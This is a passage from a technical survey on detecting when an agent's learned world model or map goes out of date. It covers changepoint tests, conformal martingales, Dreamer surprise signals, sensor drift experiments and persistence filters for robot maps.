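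Each possible run length comes with its own prediction, based only on the data since that run began. When a new observation x<sub>t</sub> arrives, the algorithm evaluates the probability π<sub>r</sub> that each run length r gave to it. It then updates the joint probability of the run length and the data in two ways:

P(r<sub>t</sub> = r + 1, x<sub>1:t</sub>) = P(r<sub>t−1</sub> = r, x<sub>1:t−1</sub>) π<sub>r</sub> (1 − H)

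P(r<sub>t</sub> = 0, x<sub>1:t</sub>) = Σ<sub>r</sub> P(r<sub>t−1</sub> = r, x<sub>1:t−1</sub>) π<sub>r</sub> H

Dividing by the total gives the probability of each run length.

Suppose an agent's standardised errors have averaged 0 for a long time, and H = 1/250. The agent expects the mean error after a change to come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. It then makes three errors of 3 in a row. The probability that a new run has begun is about 7% after the first, over 80% after the second and over 99% after the third. If the second error had been 0, the probability would have dropped to about 1%. CUSUM with the settings above would reach 7.5 after the three errors and signal a change on a fourth error of 3.

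An alarm based on this method has to use the probability that the run is short, say under 20 steps. The probability of a run length of exactly zero can't be used, because with a constant hazard the two equations imply that it equals H whatever the data. Somebody has to choose the cutoff length and the probability that triggers the alarm.

The method assumes that observations within a run are independent draws from one distribution, that the parameters of successive runs are unrelated, and that the hazard and the prior for new runs are about right. If these assumptions are wrong, it offers no limit on false alarms. When errors are correlated, a stretch of similar errors looks like a short run with its own mean, so the method tends to find changepoints that never happened. The computation per step grows with the number of observations, though dropping run lengths of negligible probability keeps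 it roughly proportional to the typical run length.

### Betting against the claim that nothing has changed

All the tests so far need a probability model of the errors. A *conformal test martingale* needs only *exchangeability*, the assumption that every ordering of the errors is equally likely. Independent draws from any fixed distribution satisfy this assumption. For each new error, the agent computes a *conformal p-value*, which is the fraction of all errors so far, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new one (with ties broken at random). If the errors are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

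An imaginary gambler now bets that they are not. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and chooses each bet before seeing the next p-value. A simple bet on small p-values multiplies the wealth by 1 − (p − 0.5), so a p-value near 0 raises it by half and one of 0.9 cuts it by 40%. For evenly spread p-values the factor averages 1, which makes the bet fair. A result called Ville's inequality then limits how lucky the gambler can get:

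P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

If the agent raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100, its chance of ever raising a false one is therefore at most 1%, however long it runs and however often it looks, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes. CUSUM can't offer this guarantee. In *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) point out that any test with a finite average time to a false alarm is certain to raise one eventually. They add that even a long average is weak protection, because a test can often raise false alarms early and still have a high average if its other runs last long enough. The wealth is an example of an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence whose expected value, if nothing has changed, is at most 1 whenever the agent stops. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) explains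 that every rule limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm is equivalent to a threshold on some e-process.

These tests react slowly to changes that come late. If every p-value after a change is close to 0, the simple bet takes 12 steps to turn 1 into 100. But a gambler who places that bet from the start typically loses about 4% of their wealth at each step before the change. The delay is then about 120 steps if the change comes after 1,000 steps, and over 1,100 if it comes after 10,000. More careful betting loses less, but Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the delay of standard conformal martingales can still grow in proportion to the time before the change.

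Their remedy is to start a new gambler at every step and divide the initial stake among them. The gambler who starts just after the change has only a small share but has lost none of it, so the delay now grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change. In the example, moving the change from step 1,000 to step 10,000 would add six or seven steps to the delay rather than a thousand. In one of their simulations, with a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, the new test reacted about 350 times faster than a martingale with a fixed betting rule when the change came at the latest time they tried. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) use a similar division of the stake in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* and prove that no test with this kind of guarantee can avoid the logarithmic growth.

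Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than normality, but it is still demanding for an agent because correlated errors violate it. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) tested a conformal martingale on a system that corrects forecasting models while they run, usually with a Kalman filter. They used five real data streams, including weather and electricity, and a 5% limit on false alarms. If the assumption had held, about 7 of the 135 runs on uncorrupted data would have raised an alarm, but all 135 did. Some of those alarms may have been correct, since nobody had established that the real streams were free of change. But the full system also raised alarms in all 60 runs on simulated streams with no change, whereas the same martingale raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs when the scores were exchangeable.

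Their design made correlation almost inevitable, because each forecast covered 96 steps and shared 95 of them with the next. The alarms made the filter adapt faster and partly reset it, and at one point in the weather data its error grew to 12 times that of the same filter without these changes. Newer detectors that limit how often false alarms occur on average fired in all 135 runs too. The most useful component was a simple fixed threshold on single errors, with no martingale. It kept the damage from isolated spikes to 5% or less on every dataset, although with one forecasting model it made predictions on clean weather data much worse.

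Harmless changes also break exchangeability. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a broader assumption by reweighting the old data to allow for a mild change in the inputs. In a simulation of a model that predicts sepsis, a shift towards younger patients, whom the training data cover well, raises no alarm, but a shift to a much older population does.

### Fixed and sliding baselines

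Most of these tests compare new errors with a baseline of earlier ones, and the choice of baseline determines which changes they can find. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) uses both common kinds: a *fixed* baseline of data from before any change, and a *sliding* baseline that always covers the most recent stretch of data.

A sliding baseline suits errors that drift for harmless reasons, as when a motor warms up or an agent is still learning. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) runs CUSUM with the settings worked through above against the last 100 values for this reason. But the baseline adapts in the same way when the drift comes from a model that is slowly going out of date. Suppose the mean error rises by 0.001 standard deviations per step. The average of the last 100 errors lags about 50 steps behind, so new errors exceed it by only 0.05 standard deviations on average, far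 below the slack of 0.5. Even if the baseline's estimates were exact, CUSUM would take over 9,000 steps on average to fire, and by then the mean error would have risen by nine standard deviations. Against a fixed baseline, it would fire within roughly 500 steps.

A sliding baseline also limits how long a test has to detect an abrupt change. After 100 steps the baseline consists entirely of errors from the changed world, so a change the test has not yet detected looks normal. Han and Qu's martingale used a sliding window of 250 steps. At the moment that contributed most of the total error on the weather data, the p-value was still as high as 0.011, because the window already contained large errors from the preceding steps. A Kalman filter has a similar effect when it estimates the quantity that changed, since each correction closes part of the gap and the innovations soon shrink back towards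 normal.

The standard conformal p-value has a milder version of the problem, because it ranks each error among all errors so far, which gradually include more from after the change. A fixed reference sample avoids this, but *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) explains that the p-values are then no longer independent, so the usual argument for the guarantee fails. Liu and colleagues keep a guarantee by deducting an allowance for uncertainty in the reference sample from each bet's return. With 1,000 reference errors and 95% confidence in the sample, a standard version of this deduction lets the wealth grow only if the average p-value differs from one half by more than about 0.043. For normally distributed errors, this corresponds to a shift of about 0.15 standard deviations. With 100 reference errors, the shift must be about 0.5 standard deviations.

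CUSUM has the same weakness with a small fixed baseline. The mean of 100 independent errors has a standard error of 0.1, and if the estimate is too low by that much, the time between false alarms falls from 19,000 steps to about 4,750. The agent also has to record a fixed baseline while the model is accurate. If the model is already stale, the test treats the stale model's errors as normal.

An agent can run one CUSUM against each kind of baseline, since both take little compute. If only the CUSUM with the fixed baseline raises an alarm, the change is probably slow, but the agent still can't tell whether it is harmless.

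## Agents that monitor their own learned world model

A continuous test needs a stream of prediction errors, and an agent with a learned world model can produce one without extra components. Much of the work on this uses Dreamer, a family of reinforcement-learning algorithms that Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019. A Dreamer agent learns a world model from experience, then trains its *policy*, the rule that chooses its actions, mostly on sequences the world model generates. After training, developers usually stop using the model's predictions.

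### Two beliefs about the same moment

At each time step *t*, a recurrent network updates h<sub>t</sub>, a running summary of what the agent has observed and done. From h<sub>t</sub> alone, the model computes a probability distribution over z<sub>t</sub>, a compact code for the upcoming camera image x<sub>t</sub>. This distribution is the prior. When x<sub>t</sub> arrives, the model combines it with h<sub>t</sub> to compute the posterior, a second distribution over the same code. The policy then chooses an action using h<sub>t</sub> and a code drawn from the posterior.

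*Surprise* is the divergence between the two:

KL( p(z<sub>t</sub> | h<sub>t</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>) ‖ p(z<sub>t</sub> | h<sub>t</sub>) )

Dreamer's training objective includes this divergence, so training reduces it in situations the agent meets often. If the world then changes, the image no longer matches the scene predicted from the agent's history, and surprise rises. The agent already needs the posterior to act, and computing the prior takes only one more pass through an existing network, so the alarm requires no extra sensor or second model. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025), which uses surprise to reject bad sensor readings, found that surprise grows in proportion to the noise injected into the sensors.

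Nott, Wang and colleagues use the same divergence to check a stored belief, and judge how large the divergence is by comparing it with simulated data. Setting a threshold by hand is simpler, but the designer has to guess how much surprise future changes will cause to choose a good one.

### A threshold that the model computes

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, let the model compute a new threshold at every step. They want to detect *novelties*, by which they mean sudden, permanent changes that nobody anticipated during training. Their method runs the network twice more with information missing. One run gets the new image and a blank history, h<sub>0</sub>, and the other gets the blank history and no image. The agent raises an alarm when this inequality fails:

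KL( p(z<sub>t</sub> | h<sub>t</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>) ‖ p(z<sub>t</sub> | h<sub>t</sub>) ) ≤ KL( p(z<sub>t</sub> | h<sub>t</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>) ‖ p(z<sub>t</sub> | h<sub>0</sub>) ) − KL( p(z<sub>t</sub> | h<sub>t</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>) ‖ p(z<sub>t</sub> | h<sub>0</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>) )

The left side is surprise. The right side measures how much the image alone brings an uninformed belief closer to the posterior. In a familiar world, the history predicts the scene well, so surprise stays below that amount.

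One test change breaks a door, so that it stays shut even though the agent has the right key. Suppose, for simplicity, that the code has only ten possible values, each standing for one scene, and that the posterior puts all its probability on "door shut". Each divergence is then minus the natural logarithm of the probability of "door shut" under the other belief. If that probability is 0.02 given the history, 0.8 given the image alone and 0.1 given the empty input, surprise is −ln(0.02) = 3.9. This is greater than the right side, ln(0.8/0.1) = 2.1, so the alarm goes off. With the same values for the image alone and the empty input, the alarm goes off whenever the probability of the observed scene given the history is below 0.1/0.8 = 0.125.

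An image can also be so strange that, without the history, it points away from the posterior. If the image alone gave "door shut" a probability of only 0.05, the right side would be negative. Because a divergence is never negative, the alarm would go off however well the history had predicted the scene.

This test needs no tuning, but it also can't be adjusted if it raises too many false alarms or reacts too slowly. Unlike CUSUM, it judges each step separately, so a small surprise that persists for a thousand steps never adds up to an alarm. The test is also approximate. Zollicoffer and colleagues point out that the KL divergence is not a true distance, so the inequality can fail even when nothing has changed.

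### Delays and false alarms

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in three groups of simulated environments, then changed the environments without letting the agents learn further. The first group is MiniGrid, a small grid world where the agent uses a key to open a door and reach a goal. The second is four Atari games. The third is from the DeepMind Control Suite, where the agent controls one of four simulated bodies and sees it only through images. The changes included reversed controls, invisible cars, longer limbs and noisy images.

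The comparison method was the recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN) from *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021). RIQN requires separate prediction networks, and Zollicoffer and colleagues trained an ensemble of five on a million transitions from the unchanged environment. The ensemble samples predictions for each feature of the observation. RIQN measures how far these samples are from what the agent observes and runs CUSUM on each feature's errors. RIQN's settings needed tuning for each environment.

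The table gives some of the average delays, counted in steps from the moment the change first became observable.

| Environment and change | Delay with the inequality | Delay with RIQN |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway (Atari), cars become invisible | 0.01 or less | 2.9 |
| Seaquest (Atari), gravity grows stronger | 45.8 | 157.3 |
| Boxing (Atari), one arm stops working | 52.6 | 347.5 |
| Walker, longer thighs | 0.01 or less | 8.1 |
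| Humanoid, weak image noise | 9.1 | 2.2 |
| Cart-pole, heavier pole | 51.9 | 6.2 |
| Quadruped, strong joint damping | 112.9 | 103.0 |

The inequality was faster in all 12 Atari tests but in only 12 of the 24 Control Suite tests. Its false-positive rate was at most 0.01 in every environment, whereas RIQN's averaged 0.31 on Atari and 0.28 on the Control Suite. On the cart-pole, where RIQN had some of its shortest delays, its false-positive rate reached 0.68. A detector that raises so many false alarms will usually raise one soon after a change, whether or not it has detected the change.

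The AUC measures how well a detector's scores separate changed from unchanged conditions across all thresholds, which helps to distinguish skill from luck. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. With the heavier pole, the AUC was 0.92 for RIQN and 0.80 for the inequality's surprise score, so RIQN did have the better signal there. With the strongly damped quadruped, the AUCs were 0.49 and 0.51, so neither could really detect the change.

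Some alarms came from gaps in the model's training. An agent that always walks through a door from left to right never learns what the door looks like from behind, so the method flags its first view of the back as novel. The model isn't out of date in this case, because it was never right about the back of the door. In a test with a disabled goal, starting the agent on both sides of the door during training raised the method's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91.

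The policy's uncertainty was little help as a warning. Zollicoffer and colleagues measured the policy's entropy, which is high when it spreads probability over many actions, and found that it was only weakly related to surprise. An agent in a changed world may therefore keep choosing actions as decisively as before.

### Comparing longer predictions with outcomes

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, work with predicted observations instead of codes. Their DreamerV3 agent predicts the next 16 observations at every step and later compares them with what happened. For each measured variable, such as a joint's speed, the error is

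e<sub>t</sub> = (1/16) Σ<sub>i=1..16</sub> |x̂<sub>t+i</sub> − x<sub>t+i</sub>|

where x̂ is the predicted value and x the measured one. A slightly wrong model may look fine one step ahead and clearly wrong after sixteen, because its mistakes build up. The price is a delay, since the agent can complete the score for any step only 16 steps later. The errors are easier to interpret than surprise, because an engineer can look up which variable went wrong.

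In one simulation, gravity increased by 50% while a two-legged figure was walking. The figure dropped to its knees, and each further fall raised the model's prediction error. In another, the gear ratio of a robot arm's elbow tripled while the arm was holding a ball in place. The average error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0, but it had peaked at around 1.5 before the fault, while the arm was fetching the ball. An alarm with a fixed threshold low enough to catch the fault would also have gone off during that normal movement. The error in predicted reward, tracked separately, rose sharply after the fault.

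Domberg and Schildbach also flew a real 600-gram quadcopter around a one-metre square and hit it with a broomstick. The error peaked, then returned to its earlier level as the drone recovered. This is a good test of whether the signal works outside a simulator, but a blow is a passing disturbance and does not leave the model out of date.

Averaging the prediction error over variables can hide a local change, just as averaging over cases can. In Domberg and Schildbach's earlier experiments, some changes disappeared into the noise of the average error, even though individual variables clearly deviated from the predictions. The same thing happened with a real one-tenth-scale model car in their follow-up, *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), where an alarm starts retraining. The average error surged when the agent moved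 from the simulator to the car. But when they later put socks on the car's rear wheels to reduce their grip, the average error barely changed, although the reward fell by about 20% and the car sometimes spun out in corners. Only the error in predicting the car's angular velocity showed a clear peak.

The car's alarm threshold was three standard deviations from a rolling mean, a sliding baseline that can miss slow changes.

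### How slowly the readings can drift

Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, studies what happens when an agent's observations go wrong gradually. Each of four simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant) has a trained policy and a separate, fairly simple network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The prediction error is the squared distance between the predicted state and the observed one. After 300 clean steps, Hong adds an offset to the velocity readings for the remaining 700. In the linear version, the offset after *t* steps is ε*t*, and ε takes 16 values from 0.0001 to 0.5. This setup simulates failing sensors rather than a stale model, since neither the robots' bodies nor their surroundings change.

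Hong uses three families of detectors and runs 80 episodes per condition. One family measures how many standard deviations the smoothed error has risen above its level in the clean steps. Another tracks the variance of the error, and the third compares recent errors with the 95th or 99th percentile of the clean ones. CUSUM was unusable here because it raised false alarms in over 95% of cases without drift.

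As ε increases, the share of episodes with an alarm jumps from near 0% to near 100% within a narrow range. For the first family, the threshold lies between 0.0001 and 0.001 in Ant and between 0.0003 and 0.004 in HalfCheetah, depending on the detector's settings. The pattern is less clear in Walker2d, where detectors raised alarms in 12% to 44% of episodes even with almost no drift.

Hong concludes that drift below the threshold is "absorbed as normal variation", but a simpler explanation may be that the episodes were too short. If the drift grows by ε per step, it takes L/ε steps to reach L, the offset a detector needs. The episode ends 700 steps after the drift begins, so the detector can succeed only if ε exceeds L/700, and the detection rate will jump at about that value. HalfCheetah's highest threshold, 0.004, corresponds to a final offset of 2.8. A ramp half as steep would need 1,400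 steps to reach that offset. Because the detectors compare new errors with a fixed baseline, longer episodes would probably have lowered the threshold.

A monitor that adjusts its own threshold really can absorb drift. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses one that raises its threshold by η(1 − α) after every alarm and lowers it by ηα after every quiet step, which holds the long-run alarm rate at α when nothing is drifting. If the monitored score climbs steadily by *c* per step, the alarm rate settles at

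α + c/η

as long as this is below 1. The total size of the drift doesn't appear in the formula. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a climb of 0.002 per step raises the alarm rate from 10% to 14%, and it stays at 14% however far the score has moved. Atarmla presents Hong's results as an instance of this theory, but the theory concerns thresholds that recalibrate themselves, and Hong's detectors used a fixed baseline.

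A second result from Atarmla applies to every kind of detector. Suppose a monitor has to tolerate harmless drift of up to *v* per step in either direction. If a fault pushes the readings up by 2*v* per step while harmless drift pulls them down by *v*, the readings rise by *v* per step. Harmless drift alone could cause the same rise, so no analysis of the readings can distinguish the two cases. This is a worst case, and knowing which harmless drifts are likely could help.

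A larger world model did not help Hong's robots detect drift either. In HalfCheetah, the largest of three networks had a 43% lower error on clean data than the smallest, but the detection threshold barely changed. Hong attributes this to the detector dividing by the normal spread of the errors, so a more accurate model doesn't improve detection if signal and noise shrink together. That fits the result but doesn't explain why a better model should respond less to the drift.

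The choice of detector and threshold matters more in *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026). It trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft, then gradually altered the spacecraft's dynamics over 200 steps, which makes a learned model stale. Of eight detectors, an ensemble of learned dynamics models separated changed from clean flights best, with an AUC of 0.87. Yet on average it raised its alarm only after 326 of the 334 remaining steps, because its threshold was the highest score it had produced on clean validation data. A detector that uses statistics of recent readings, such as means and slopes, had an AUC of 0.80 and raised its alarm after 81 steps. Most of the other detectors had looser thresholds, so part of this difference in delay comes from accepting more false alarms.

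### Was the periodic drift really undetectable?

Hong also tested a sinusoidal offset, ε sin(2π · 0.01 · *t*), which completes one cycle every 100 steps. No detector found it in any robot, even at ε = 0.5. Hong concludes that the prediction error contains no information about such drift, so no detector could find it, however sensitive. Hong attributes this to positive and negative deviations cancelling over each cycle.

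That explanation doesn't fit the error measure, because the errors are squared and a deviation in either direction makes them larger. If a swing of amplitude *a* were added to one component of an unrelated error, the average squared error would rise by *a*²/2.

The linear and periodic drifts also differ in size at the same ε. Linear drift reaches 700ε, while periodic drift never exceeds ε. As evidence that the signal is absent, Hong compares the power of the prediction error in HalfCheetah at ε = 0.01, which was about 200 times its normal level under linear drift and 0.8 times under periodic drift. But at that setting linear drift ends at 7 and periodic drift never exceeds 0.01, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of periodicity itself.

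HalfCheetah's strictest detector settings needed a ramp that ended near 2.8, so it makes sense that they missed a swing of 0.5. But the most sensitive settings caught ramps that ended near 0.2, so something besides its size seems to make the slow swing harder to detect for methods that look only at how large one-step errors are. This is possibly because the reading the model starts from and the reading it should predict carry almost the same offset. The swing changes by at most 0.06ε from one step to the next but can change by 0.96ε over 16 steps, so the longer predictions of Domberg and Schildbach might reveal it.

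A detector could also use the sign of each error, which squaring discards. Suppose the periodic drift makes the signed errors oscillate with an amplitude of a quarter of the noise's standard deviation. Single errors would not stand out. But if the noise were independent from one error to the next, comparing 700 signed errors with a sine wave of the right period would give a result 4.7 standard deviations from zero. A real test would be weaker, because a walking robot's errors are unlikely to be independent and the agent would have to search over possible periods.

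Hong's experiments therefore support the narrower claim that three families of detectors that track the size of one-step prediction errors missed oscillations at one slow frequency, at amplitudes up to 0.5. The experiments did not test other frequencies, signed errors or longer predictions.

### When the robot falls first

An alarm can come too late even when the drift is large. At ε = 0.05, Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, fell on average 25 steps after the drift began, when the offset had reached 1.25 and no detector had raised an alarm. Hong calls this "collapse before awareness" and explains that the detectors need about 50 steps of drifting data.

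Hopper's detection threshold lies between 0.007 and 0.012, so this drift was at least four times as fast as one the detectors could catch. Faster drift made detection less likely because the robot fell sooner. But at much higher values of ε, the errors grew fast enough to trigger an alarm before the fall.

Even with almost no drift, about half of Hopper's runs ended in a fall. The more stable HalfCheetah and Ant did not fall before an alarm. Hong recommends monitoring fragile machines from outside the agent.

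### What simulations leave unknown about real machines

Hong's thresholds come from tests on simulated robots without cameras, with artificial offsets added to a few readings. The world models were simple networks without a memory of past steps, so they could not produce the two estimates of the current state that Dreamer compares. It is unknown whether surprise has a similar threshold. Zollicoffer and colleagues used Dreamer, but only in simulation and mostly with sudden changes.

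Prediction error is normally higher and less steady on real hardware than in simulation. For Domberg and Schildbach's quadcopter, the error fluctuated more in the real flight than in the simulated one. The quadcopter's vertical speed also lagged behind the predictions throughout, probably because the real drone climbed more slowly than the simulated one. An alarm on vertical speed would have gone off because of an error that was there from the start.

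Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, monitored a real two-armed robot that handled cables in a data centre under a technician's remote control. They compared two measures as signs of failure, prediction error and the spread of the model's predictions, which is available before the outcome is known. The spread classified 92.0% of test runs correctly and prediction error 87.9%. With only 16 test runs, that difference is less than one run. Most of the failures were dropped cables, so the study measures how well the model detects a task going wrong, which can happen without any lasting change in the world.

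An alarm's calibration can also become outdated. Ward and colleagues set their threshold using normal runs and warn that hardware wear or sensor drift can invalidate its false-alarm rate. *Foresight* (2026) monitors robots using a world model's predicted codes, and includes tests on real robots. Its false-alarm control likewise depends on calibration runs that match the conditions of use. Someone therefore has to collect new data from normal runs from time to time.

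Short tests also provide little evidence of how often a detector would raise false alarms over a working day. Domberg and Schildbach's model car makes 20 decisions per second, so a false-positive rate of 0.01 per step would mean 12 false alarms a minute. To show that a detector raises no more than one an hour, researchers would need to run it for many hours of normal operation, at 72,000 steps per hour. Each of Hong's episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps.

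## Robot maps that estimate whether each object is still there

A prediction error requires an observation, so the monitors described so far test only the part of a model that covers what the agent senses now. A robot that works in one building for months senses a small part of it at any moment and relies on its stored map of the rest when it plans. It may choose a route past a storeroom it last entered on Tuesday. It has to judge how likely the map is to still be right about each place it can't currently sense.

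Most such maps come from *simultaneous localisation and mapping* (SLAM), in which a robot maps an unfamiliar place while working out its own position on the map. Standard methods search for the robot and landmark positions that together best explain all the sensor readings. They assume a static world, in which landmarks never move and the robot adds landmarks to the map but never removes them. Real buildings are mostly *semi-static*, meaning that objects stay put while the robot watches but may move between its visits. Software that looks for motion between consecutive camera frames misses these changes. Qian, Chatrath and colleagues (2022) warn in *POCD* that undetected changes lead to poor localisation and lost robots.

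### The persistence filter

Rosen, Mason and Leonard (2016), in *Towards Lifelong Feature-Based Mapping in Semi-Static Environments*, keep a separate running estimate of the *persistence* of each object on the map, which is the probability that the object is still where the robot recorded it. They take the mathematics from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to occur.

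Let T be the time that an object stays in place after the robot first detects it. The filter starts from a prior for T, which determines the survival function S(t), the probability that the object stays longer than t. If the object is equally likely to leave at any moment, with a rate λ, then

S(t) = e<sup>−λt</sup>

and the average stay is 1/λ. The filter also needs two error rates for the robot's object detector. The miss rate P<sub>M</sub> is the probability that the detector fails to report an object that is there, and the false-detection rate P<sub>F</sub> is the probability that it reports one that has gone.

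Bayes' rule then gives the persistence at time t, after a series of looks with results Y:

P(T ≥ t | Y) = P(Y | T ≥ t) S(t) / P(Y)

If the object is still there, it was there at every look, so with h sightings and m misses the first factor is (1 − P<sub>M</sub>)<sup>h</sup> P<sub>M</sub><sup>m</sup>. The denominator must also include the cases where the object left earlier, in any of the gaps between looks. In each case, any later sightings would be false detections. Rosen and colleagues add up these cases, weighting each by the prior probability of leaving in that gap. A new look multiplies every term by a known factor, so the robot can keep a running total without returning to old data.

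With a constant rate, the whole filter reduces to two rules. While the robot isn't looking, persistence shrinks by a factor of e<sup>−λΔ</sup> over a period Δ. When the robot looks, the odds that the object is still there change by one of two factors:

- a miss multiplies them by P<sub>M</sub> / (1 − P<sub>F</sub>)
- a sighting multiplies them by (1 − P<sub>M</sub>) / P<sub>F</sub>

### Looking and not finding

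Suppose mugs stay in place for 10 days on average, and the detector has a miss rate of 0.2 and a false-detection rate of 0.001. The robot recorded a mug a week ago and hasn't been back. The table shows the probability that the mug is still there, both now and after the robot returns and looks. The last column repeats the calculation for a detector with a false-detection rate of 0.2.

| What the robot has done since recording the mug | Persistence, false-detection rate 0.001 | Persistence, false-detection rate 0.2 |
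|---|---|---|
| Stayed away for 7 days | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| Then looked once and missed it | 0.165 | 0.198 |
| Then looked twice and missed it both times | 0.038 | 0.058 |
| Then looked once and saw it | 0.999 | 0.798 |

A miss multiplies the odds that the mug is still there by about 0.2, and a sighting multiplies them by 800. A sighting raises the odds so much because this detector almost never reports a mug that isn't there. With the worse detector, a sighting multiplies the odds by only 4.

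When a robot looks for an object and doesn't find it, that miss is strong evidence that the object is gone, and it lowers persistence by as much as another 11 days away would. If the robot doesn't look, it gains no evidence, and persistence changes only because time passes. Software that records a miss when the robot didn't look can quickly ruin a map. For example, if the robot has just seen the mug and then records a miss each time it drives through some other room, five such misses lower persistence from 0.999 to 0.20. *Which Objects Stay?* (Canh, Zhang and Chong, 2026) therefore sorts each visit into three outcomes: a hit if the robot saw the object in its place, a miss if the place was visible but the robot didn't find the object there, and no evidence otherwise. The software traces lines of sight through the depth images to decide whether a place was visible.

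The rules treat every look as independent, but if a cereal box hides the mug from the camera, two looks from the same spot will fail for the same reason. The second miss in the table then adds no evidence, and persistence should stay at 0.165. Moving to another viewpoint before looking again makes the independence assumption more reasonable.

Rosen and colleagues used simulated sightings of a single object to compare the filter with a rule that accepts the detector's latest output. The filter made better decisions about when to remove the object from the map, but the rule sometimes had a lower average error over time, when the detector was accurate and visits were rare. In those conditions the last sighting was usually still right, so the filter's falling confidence that the object was still there increased its error.

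If objects disappear at a constant rate, an object's chance of remaining doesn't depend on how long it has already been there. A mug that has stood on the same shelf for a year has the same 0.50 chance of lasting another unseen week as one that arrived this morning. Rosen and colleagues offer a prior for unknown rates that gives equal probability to each order of magnitude. If the average stay could be anything from one day to a thousand, this prior gives a newly recorded object a 0.64 chance of lasting a week. An object that the robot has just confirmed after 100 days in place has a 0.97 chance of lasting another week. The rate can also vary with the time of day, such as dropping to zero overnight in an office that is closed.

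### Things that come back

The persistence filter assumes that an object never returns once it has gone. This is reasonable for a demolished wall, but not for a parking space, where cars come and go. Suppose a detector is wrong 10% of the time, whether or not a car is there, and has found a space empty a hundred times in a row. Each of those readings divided the odds that a car is present by nine, and each new sighting multiplies them by nine. The detector therefore has to see a newly parked car about a hundred times before the filter rates it as more likely present than absent.

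*Perpetua* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Nashed and colleagues, 2025) adds an *emergence filter*, which estimates whether a missing object has returned, using the persistence filter's equations with presence and absence swapped. The robot runs the persistence filter until the probability of presence falls below 0.05, then runs the emergence filter until that probability rises above 0.95, then switches back. Each filter holds up to five candidate rates, because the same space may empty after ten minutes at noon and after nine hours on a working day. The program learns these rates from past observations and predicts with the one that currently fits best.

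The test used photographs of a university car park, taken every five minutes for over 30 days, and an ordinary object detector supplied the sightings. The score was balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on occupied and empty spaces and is 0.5 for guessing. On one view of the car park, the new method scored 0.82, while the original filter scored 0.51 even with learned rates and several candidates. Another version of the persistence filter, which favours the latest observation, scored 0.81. On a second view, methods that learn regular patterns over time did better for predictions more than ten hours ahead.

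### Scoring whole objects

Many maps divide space into small cells and update each cell separately. If someone moves a wall of boxes and the robot sees only one end of the now-empty space, it clears the cells there but leaves the rest of the wall on the map. The cells are not independent, however, and *Online Probabilistic Change Detection in Feature-based Maps* (Nobre, Heckman and colleagues, 2018) models the tendency of neighbouring features to persist or vanish together.

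POCD handles this by keeping one belief per object. It stores an estimate *l* of how much the object's shape or position differs from the map, and a *stationarity score* *v* between 0 and 1 for how likely the object is to have stayed put. When the robot sees part of the object, it measures the mismatch Δ with the map and computes its likelihood as a mixture:

p(Δ | l, v) = v N(Δ; l, τ²) + (1 − v) U(Δ)

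The normal distribution N covers the small mismatches that sensor noise of size τ causes in an unmoved object. The uniform distribution U covers the arbitrary mismatches that a moved object can produce. Suppose *v* averages 0.8, *l* is 0, τ is 10 cm and U extends 2 metres either way. A mismatch of 5 cm then has a 98% chance of being noise, and one of 40 cm has a 2% chance. A second input indicates whether objects of this kind usually move. When the expected score falls below a threshold, the robot discards the whole object, including the parts it hasn't seen, and maps it again. Qian, Chatrath and colleagues tested the method on recordings from a real warehouse, where an ordinary map kept remnants of box walls that had moved between runs. Their method produced a map without these remnants, but it relied on a separate system for the robot's position.

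*Where Did I Leave My Glasses?* (Bogenberger, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) extends the score to objects out of view. A language model labels each kind of object as usually static or usually moving, so the score of an unseen chair decays faster than that of an unseen coffee table. The decay stops at the removal threshold, so the robot never deletes an object just because it hasn't looked. It keeps removed objects on a separate list so that it can recognise them if they turn up elsewhere.

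### Laser maps

Outdoor robots and cars often map with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. In *Ephemerality meets LiDAR-based Lifelong Mapping*, Gil, Lee and colleagues (2025) score each point separately, because some changes, such as a heap of sand gradually growing on a building site, don't add or remove a whole object. Their system, ELite, gives every point two scores for how likely it is to be temporary. The local score covers a single recording session and is high for a moving car. The global score combines sessions using Bayes' rule, so it rises for a place where cars keep parking and falls for a new wall that is there on every visit. In recordings of one campus spanning four years, a new building started with a fairly high global score, which fell as later sessions confirmed it. Gil and colleagues had no labelled data on changes between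 sessions, so their evidence for this part consists of example scenes.

The global score also helps the robot align each new session with the old map, because points that are likely to be permanent get more weight. A small error in the robot's estimate of its position can make unmoved walls look moved, while *LT-mapper* (2021) calls change detection trivial for perfectly aligned maps. But ELite's scores do not decay between visits as the persistence filter's do, so a loading bay last scanned a year ago still looks as reliable as it did on the day of that scan.

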